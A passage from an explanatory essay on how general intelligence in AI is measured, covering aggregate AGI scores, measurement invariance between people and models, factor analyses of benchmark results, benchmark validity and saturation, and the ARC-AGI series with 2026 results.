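Fourati's final score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 0.60 for Even and about 0.45 for Uneven. On the published results, GPT-5 falls from a plain average of 58 per cent (Fourati's figure) to a final score of 24 per cent, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

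GPT-5's score of 24 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati treats its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This value was meant to be too small to affect the results, but a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets a geometric mean of 0.25 if the zero is replaced with a millionth and 0.50 if it is replaced with a thousandth. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage, its final score would rise from 24 to about 36 per cent. GPT-5's abilities are certainly uneven, but the exact figure of 24 per cent means very little.

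Fourati defends the measure by pointing out that 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that a stronger version of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match, and benchmark scores depend on how hard the makers chose to make the questions.

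The choice of formula affects how we measure progress but not which systems count as AGI, because every formula gives 100 per cent only to a system with full marks in every domain. Legg's rule that one failure disqualifies a machine works like using a system's lowest domain score as its overall score. Fourati rejects using the lowest score to measure progress because GPT-5 would stay at zero until its memory improved, however much it gained elsewhere.

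### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists measure *digit span* by reading out a string of digits and asking the person to repeat it. Most adults can repeat about seven, because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model can still draw on the digits when it answers, because they are in its *context window*, the text it can process at once, so the task is more like copying from a page. Digit span may therefore measure working memory in a person and the length of the context window in a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on the battery's tests of working memory in text, which include similar tasks.

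If so, digit span lacks measurement invariance between people and models, since the same score would not show the same ability in both. In symbols, invariance requires that

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. A simple model of one test item is

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the expected score of someone with average ability, λ is the loading, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as luck.

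Suppose that α is 7 digits and λ is 1.2 digits for people, with ξ in standard deviations from the human average. People one standard deviation above average then repeat 8.2 digits on average. By the same formula, a model that repeats 1,000 digits has a working memory about 828 standard deviations above the human average. A much more sensible conclusion is that the formula doesn't apply to the model.

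To check for invariance, researchers collect answers from many members of both groups, estimate α and λ separately for each, and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If the loadings differ, the item is a better indicator of the ability in one group than in the other. If only the intercepts differ, comparing the groups' average scores is still misleading. For example, people whose language has short words for digits may repeat longer lists of digits without having better memories.

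Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the check with a personality questionnaire. One item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the differences in their answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 per cent. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

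This result is a good reason to distrust GPT-4's personality scores, but a much weaker reason to distrust its scores on tests of ability. The 100 runs also came from a single model, so they differed mainly because of randomness in its choice of words, whereas the 470 people differed for other reasons. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. Using many models would be better, but it is unclear which models would make a representative sample. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of the same few.

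### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI instead. They compare a machine's IQ score to the reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead.

They have two main objections. One is that psychologists chose and calibrated the questions using people, so the link between score and ability may not hold for anything else. The other is that a machine may not have the ability in the same form, because psychologists developed concepts like personality by studying creatures with bodies and social lives.

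They also object that many studies were almost certain to find a resemblance between models and people. On a personality scale from 1 to 5, human averages are usually close to the middle. Because questionnaires word some items in reverse, a model that always picks the same option also scores near the middle. Its average then resembles a human one, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

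Sühr and colleagues warn that exam results can encourage misplaced trust, and mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. They do not show that the lawyers relied on a model's bar exam score, but the incident does show that passing an exam is very different from doing legal work safely.

They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. However, the ranking seems to hold only if the models learned from the same data. People learn from very different data, so a machine that beats them on one test may lose to them on a similar one.

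How much of this applies to *A Definition of AGI* depends on how its scores relate to the traits they measure. In a *reflective* model, a hidden trait causes the scores, as Spearman believed of g. In a *formative* model, the scores make up the trait. The overall AGI score is formative because Hendrycks's team chose its parts and weights, so it doesn't require a single hidden cause. Sühr and colleagues' objection is weaker against the total than against the individual tests, which the team uses to test whether machines have the "underlying" abilities that people have. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-authored both papers, so the two positions may be less opposed than they look.

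### Are all ten abilities necessary?

A defender of the battery could say that it tests for necessary conditions of general intelligence. A high score may not prove that a machine has general intelligence, but a machine that can't remember a name for two days clearly lacks something that people have. Hendrycks's team similarly treats the datasets it uses as usually "necessary but not sufficient" for showing that a machine can do a task.

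This defence works well if the claim is only that the machine differs from a well-educated adult, but it is much less convincing about general intelligence. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, would have scored zero in visual and auditory processing, but she earned a degree and wrote several books. The ten abilities are necessary for general intelligence only if all generally intelligent systems would get 100 per cent, not just some of them.

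The results also depend on what testers count as part of the machine. Suppose an AI system writes notes to a file after every conversation and reads them before the next. It might remember your name for years, yet it would fail the memory tests if testers treated the file as an external tool and removed it. Hendrycks's team calls such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long context window is an inefficient substitute for memory and can't hold weeks of experience. They also argue that searching for facts doesn't replace learning from experience.

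These are good reasons to doubt that present workarounds are as good as human memory. But if a workaround is worse, tests that last for weeks should show this even with the workaround left on. It is also hard to say why a notes file is a workaround when written reasoning is not. GPT-5 took the battery in a mode that can reason step by step in writing before it answers, which may have helped it with logic much as notes would have helped it with memory.

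### Google DeepMind's alternative

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid this problem by testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Their memory tests would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They admit that a model could seem more intelligent because of the software around it, as a person might with a calculator, and that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They want testers to settle such cases test by test and to give people the same tools as the machines.

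The framework, which Legg helped to write, also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Knowledge comes under memory instead of having its own domain. Testers would measure speed on every task, but the framework doesn't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so someone deaf and blind, like Helen Keller, would fare better under their framework.

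One proposal would compare AI systems with real people instead of using fixed pass marks. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would take the same tests as the AI systems, under the same conditions. The tests would be private, and an independent organisation would check them. Each system would get ten percentiles, one for each faculty, showing what share of the sample it beats.

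Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fit that description. If people's scores follow a bell curve in every faculty and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be 1 in 1,024. A machine that just beats the median in every faculty would therefore be more consistent than most people, though many of them would still beat it in their best faculties.

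So far the battery is a plan. The paper's profiles are of three invented systems, because good tests for several faculties do not yet exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the gaps in testing are largest.

Burnell and colleagues treat the results as evidence of general intelligence, not as a definition of it. They think a system that lags behind people in any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny, since no sample of people covers everything humans can do. They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings with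 people. Researchers still have to test whether the scores predict such failures.

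## Statistical studies: do AI benchmarks share one factor?

AI leaderboards usually have separate columns for subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, as if each benchmark measured a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this assumption naive and contrasts it with the opposite one, that a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. A machine that beats people on fifty benchmarks has shown great breadth if they measure fifty separate abilities, but if they mostly measure one, the last forty-five wins add little to the first five.

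To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have applied psychologists' factor methods to AI models.

### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) was one of the early large studies. For the version published in 2024, they downloaded the results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so they kept only 591. They used twelve tests of maths, reading, common sense and subject knowledge. In one question, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to choose what she does next.

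All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance.

Part of this strength comes from the length and overlap of the tests. Long tests contain less random error, and six of the twelve had more than 500 questions. The average correlation among the six shorter tests was 0.63. The three measures of subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were effectively one test counted three times. None of the twelve covered spatial ability or short-term memory.

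Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Achievement alone could raise scores on many tests, since developers can raise a model's skill with training data, as Chollet pointed out. Ilić and Gignac also found that the factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, so it partly reflects model size.

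### Predicting one benchmark from others

Most of those models were small, and leading systems have since become far more capable, but the general factor is still there. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

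Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which included tests of coding, vision, web search and long documents. The resulting table was 77 per cent empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the others. In simplified form, their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights:

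predicted score = benchmark average + (first number × first weight) + (second number × second weight)

Suppose a model's numbers are 2 and −1. A coding benchmark has an average of 50 and weights of 10 and 5, so the model's predicted score is 50 + 20 − 5 = 65. A maths benchmark has the same average and weights of 10 and −5, so its predicted score there is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75. The first number works like general ability, and the second shows whether the model is relatively better at coding or maths.

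Predictions were best when each model was described by two numbers, with a typical error of 4.6 points. Adding a third number made them worse. Five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores with a typical error of 3.9 points. These were graduate-level science questions, a very hard general exam, programming contests, a broad multi-subject exam and the first set of ARC puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release plus five of the model's own scores, with a typical error of 4.8 points.

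This is good evidence that a model's results on the usual benchmarks are largely redundant. But the tests-only criterion also depends on tests that haven't been devised yet, and the method can't handle those. It has to estimate a benchmark's average and weights from the scores of models that have already taken it, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models.

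### Epoch's index and a second dimension

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

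expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The scale is arbitrary and puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50 per cent and a model at 160 should score 73 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 should score 95 per cent. Because the formula estimates every benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results, it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

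The formula gives each model one number because it assumes a single dimension, so that number is not evidence that only one exists. The models' actual scores fit the formula well, which is better evidence. Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks. The median was only slightly lower, at 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding.

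Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component explained only about half the variance, so a single number doesn't capture all the differences between models. This doesn't contradict the higher figures elsewhere, because a first component usually explains more of the variance in a few similar benchmarks than in a large, varied set. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

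Later data support part of this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general index would predict. The weakness in maths may be disappearing, since two recent versions scored within a point of their general index in maths.

It is less clear what the second dimension measures. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found several Claude models near one end of their second dimension, but competition maths fell on the same side as web-search tasks, with coding on the other. In Epoch AI's analysis, maths was on the opposite side from computer tasks. The second dimension is probably real, but it changes too much with the choice of benchmarks to be a well-defined ability yet.

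### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

If one factor dominates, a benchmark's name may be a poor guide to what it measures. Psychologists use two comparisons to check whether a test measures what its name suggests. Tests of the same attribute should agree (*convergent validity*), and tests of different attributes should agree less (*discriminant validity*). For example, two anxiety questionnaires should rank people similarly, and a spelling test should rank them differently.

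In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks. They tested 53 models themselves instead of relying on published scores, and labelled each benchmark with what its makers meant it to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

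Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues also tested this by predicting models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they first used one ability score per model and then a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the separate scores improved predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. A machine that beats humans on both kinds of benchmark has therefore not clearly shown two separate abilities.

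Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently, and some were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them bad tests, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

The way a benchmark is scored also mattered. Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another language model) had about twice the effect of sharing a label, so some of what looks like a common ability may be skill at a particular kind of test.

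BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading about what it measures. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ gives an order closer to that of the reasoning benchmarks than to that of the other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report.

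The comparison can separate attributes when they differ enough. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so they do well on tests of refusal and badly on tests of over-refusal. For these pairs, using separate scores improved predictions by 0.062. But Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor before comparing capability benchmarks, which could have hidden smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge in AI models. Reasoning and vocabulary also correlate in people, and psychologists can still tell them apart by studying what remains after they account for g.

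### What else could produce the factor

Release date could inflate the correlations between AI benchmarks. If every lab's models improve at everything each year, a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 will show strong correlations even between unrelated abilities. Age has the same effect in a primary school, where children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older.

Krakauer tested this with 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder maths, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. For benchmarks x and y and release date t, the correlation that remains is

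(r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.875 with each other and at 0.75 with release date, which is close to the averages in Krakauer's data. The result is

(0.875 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.71

After this correction the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. Steady progress over time therefore strengthens the general factor but doesn't account for most of it.

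Dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of these shares gives an effective number of benchmarks, which measures how many ways the models differ, not how well they do. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 5. Krakauer's five give about 1.2 before he corrects for release date and 1.6 afterwards.

Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size (their number of parameters), so correcting for release date is not enough. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as keeping track of shuffled objects. After he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

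He argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of what the tasks had in common. In his own model, two factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. But unlike the standard analysis, his model includes size and converts the scores to a *logit* scale, log(s/(100 − s)), where s is the percentage correct. When he changed only the scale, he got almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The number of factors therefore depended on the scale he used for the scores, not on whether he included size.

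The logit scale matters most near the top of a benchmark, where it enlarges small differences. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67. On the ordinary percentage scale, a benchmark can hardly separate the leading models once they have all nearly mastered it.

Suppose the real differences between models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Real differences then account for about 99 per cent of the variance in scores. If the models improve until their real differences have a standard deviation of only 1 point, that share falls to 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 31 per cent. Two benchmarks like this would correlate at only 0.31 even if they measured exactly the same ability.

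This complicates Krakauer's most striking result. On four of his benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among the four released after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that the general factor is splitting as models specialise. But by then leading models were close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks. Four models are also far too few, as Krakauer accepts. They can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. When he added models one at a time and kept the older ones, the first component always explained at least 90 per cent of the variance.

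He also looked for specialisation by removing the general component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing their weighted sum forces what is left of each model's scores to add up to about zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others, so the correlations will average about −1/4 whatever the benchmarks measure. The pairs that stayed positive, such as harder maths with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), are more informative.

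Many models are versions of the same few, so 500 of them may provide little more evidence than 50 unrelated ones. Even models from rival companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer notes that correlations between benchmark scores could therefore come from shared data instead of a shared mechanism.

Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train their models for them. This will strengthen the general factor if the richest companies train for all the benchmarks, but weaken it and create smaller factors if each company trains for different ones.

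| Problem | Likely effect on the general factor | Who corrects for it |
|---|---|---|
| Later models are better at everything | Strengthens it | Krakauer removes the trend over time. Desai and colleagues repeat their analysis for older and newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts for date and, for some models, training compute. |
| Larger models are better at everything | Strengthens it | Kearns controls for the number of parameters. |
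| Many models are related | Makes the evidence look stronger than it is | Ilić and Gignac remove near-copies. Desai and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole families of models. |
| Scores reach the ceiling | Weakens it among the best models | Kearns, Zeng and Papailiopoulos and Epoch AI use the logit scale. Desai and colleagues drop benchmarks with little spread. |
| Developers train for known tests | Could strengthen or weaken it | None of these studies |

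The factor still appears after each correction anyone has tried, though no study has combined them all. The gap in the last row is the most serious. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, which guards against developers publishing only their best results, but developers can train a model for a benchmark no matter who runs it.

### How narrow is the factor?

Researchers can check how far the factor extends by giving models tests from outside the usual benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with both patients and healthy people. The first was Raven's pattern puzzles. The second requires the test-taker to search boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes that can no longer contain one. The third requires them to sort cards by a rule, such as colour, and notice when the rule changes without warning. Ten models from 2025 took each test in text and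 in pictures.

A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven ordinary benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but clearly above zero. So the general factor extends at least somewhat beyond the tests that developers usually report.

The picture version of Raven's puzzles was an exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks, but at 0.87 with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among the six models that had scores on both. These samples are too small to establish a separate visual factor, but the results suggest that a mostly text-based battery could miss one.

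People and models also found different versions of the puzzles harder. In earlier research, people solved 81 per cent of the picture puzzles, while nine volunteers solved about 44 per cent of the text ones. Models usually did better with text, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both groups. The general factor therefore ranks models against other models, and a model's position on it can't replace a direct comparison with people on each kind of test.

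Long-term memory is a clearer gap. GPT-5 scored near the top on the general factor when it came out, even though it scored zero for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Few of the usual benchmarks would have revealed this, because they rarely require a model to remember anything between sessions. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them lack, just as it would find no g among identical people.

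The usual sets of AI benchmarks load mainly on one factor. This factor is fairly broad among the tasks people commonly give language models, covering knowledge, maths, coding and the use of software tools. It is narrow compared with everything a person can do, but the studies can't show how narrow, because they include only existing tests that many models have taken.

### Correlations and theory

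There are two possible reasons why one factor explains so much, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". A student might improve in every subject because she has learned to think more clearly (deep), or because her parents have hired a separate tutor for each one (contingent). Her marks could look the same either way. But if the school adds a new subject, we should expect her to do well in it only in the first case.

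The deep explanation is that a single underlying ability improves AI models' performance on many tasks. The contingent explanation is that developers work separately on each ability customers want, and the best-funded developers improve them all. Early language models got better at many tasks through general training on web text, which favours the deep explanation. Claude's uneven profile and developers' heavy investment in industry-specific training data slightly favour the contingent one. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, a machine could beat humans on every test its developers prepared it for and still fail a new one that people find easy.

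Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need a theory before they can say what benchmark scores measure. A *nomological network* is a set of predicted links between an ability, other abilities and observable results. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. On their account, the meaning of "reasoning" depends on its place in the network, so no single test can define it.

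He describes four steps. Researchers first state which tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities. For example, they might predict that reasoning will correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They then build a test for each task and check it. Two independent tests of continuing a number sequence should agree, and reasoning scores used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should predict how well the model fills them in. Next, they compare the correlations between test scores across many models with their predictions. Finally, they revise either the tests or the theory where the results and predictions conflict.

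The results of Desai and colleagues show this kind of conflict. Theories of human abilities predict that reasoning and knowledge will be partly distinct, but the benchmarks barely separate them. The benchmarks may be poor, or the two abilities may be less distinct in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have much less experience designing tests than psychologists do. He also accepts that a theory of human abilities is only a starting point and may not fit machines.

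Borsboom's objection to this approach is that correlations, however large, can never show that a test is valid, because a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that if such a cause exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so checking them is at least a necessary step. If no such cause exists, the correlations still give us some reason to describe a model's behaviour with words like "reasoning".

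That is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't help us choose between the deep and contingent explanations, which predict much the same correlations. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts results on an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for. But outsiders don't know what a model has trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for it.

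A developer could test for a shared ability more directly by taking two copies of a model, giving one extra training in coding alone, and comparing their results in maths, vision and planning. If the trained copy improves at all three, that would be good evidence of a shared ability. If it improves only at coding, the developer will have to train the other abilities separately.

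## The record of AI tests: how they are built, passed and replaced

Researchers who look for a general factor have to use existing benchmarks, and critics have long doubted that these measure anything very general. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected that AI researchers treated success on a few popular benchmarks as progress towards general AI. They argued that the benchmarks lacked construct validity as measures of anything so broad. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

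### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how well benchmark-makers support their claims. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, and the standard for evidence was low, since suggesting that the design captured what users wanted could be enough. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

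Only 32 per cent of the papers compared the models with a human baseline. To find out whether machines beat people on the tests in the other papers, researchers would first have to give those tests to people.

The choice of questions also limits what a good score can show. The 3/n bound requires questions drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, but only 17 per cent of the benchmarks drew any of their questions this way. Many researchers used whatever questions were easily available. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from the AIME, an American school maths competition that bans calculators. The competition's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't show how well it handles large numbers.

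A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which a model may get wrong even when it knows the answer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix. OpenAI looked at the tasks that models often failed and found that the automatic checks for many of them rejected correct solutions. This is a problem for the tests-only criterion, under which one loss disqualifies a machine, because somebody would have to check the test after every loss.

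### How fast benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

saturation index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would produce. The index is 1 if the two models tie and e^(−4), or about 0.02, if the gap is twice the standard error.

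Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model gets 90 per cent of them right and the fifth-best gets 86 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues' method gives a standard error of 8.2 points, and so an index of 0.79. They call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 43 per cent of those less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old. Benchmarks can evidently saturate within two years, but the difference between the age groups may be due to chance.

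The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The usual formula would give 1.5 points in this example instead of 8.2, and an index of 0.0005. They replace the number of questions in that formula with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't distort the comparison. When they tried the full number, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five ranging from very low to very high. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so their comparisons between benchmarks are more trustworthy than the total.

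Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With 10,000 questions and the same two scores, the index in the example would fall from 0.79 to 0.47. Benchmarks that experts put together also seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

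The index doesn't use human scores. Five models that all scored 30 per cent would get an index of 1, even if people scored 90, and a benchmark can still distinguish between models long after they have all overtaken people. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid, because it means models have mastered the task. If the benchmark isn't valid, the models may still have weaknesses that it is too coarse to detect.

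ARC-AGI was one of their examples of a benchmark that had lasted. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize, ten models had tied at 98.5 per cent on its first version.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is a good example of how people replace tests, because its makers have done so twice and are preparing to do it again. They choose tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one task, the first grid of each pair has green loops and the second has the same loops filled with yellow. The test-taker must then draw the partner of a new grid. OpenAI's language models improved slowly at first, from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's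 o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public puzzles, but the scores come from a separate set that the foundation doesn't publish.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which reported these scores, also announced a second version for 2025. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles tend to combine several rules. For example, you might have to move each shape towards the wall of its own colour but delete any shape with a hole in it. The foundation holds a yearly competition on these puzzles, with strict limits on computing power. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Yi-Chia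 Chen's winning entry had to run offline on hidden puzzles. Commercial models can use more computing power, and the best of them, GPT-6.2, had reached 95.8 per cent by November.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. At each step a machine receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no goal. It might press an arrow, see a small square move, and discover some moves later that the square can pass through a wall only after touching something yellow. The score depends on the number of actions, and a machine gets 100 per cent only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

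The table gives scores from ARC Prize, Faisal, and Zeng and colleagues on games that the foundation keeps semi-private. A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, and the foundation uses two.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
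| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first version lasted about five years. When the third came out, the news site The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated, although the second was only about a year old. Less than six months after the third version's release, Astra had nearly completed it.

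The foundation also studied how Astra played. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it noted the level, the direction a central hub was facing and the length of each moving part, then worked out which control did what. These notes are better evidence of reasoning than the score alone, because they make it unlikely that Astra was recalling stored answers or pressing buttons until something worked. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, was impressed. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and that success on ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task".

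### The model and the software around it

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises conversations that get too long.

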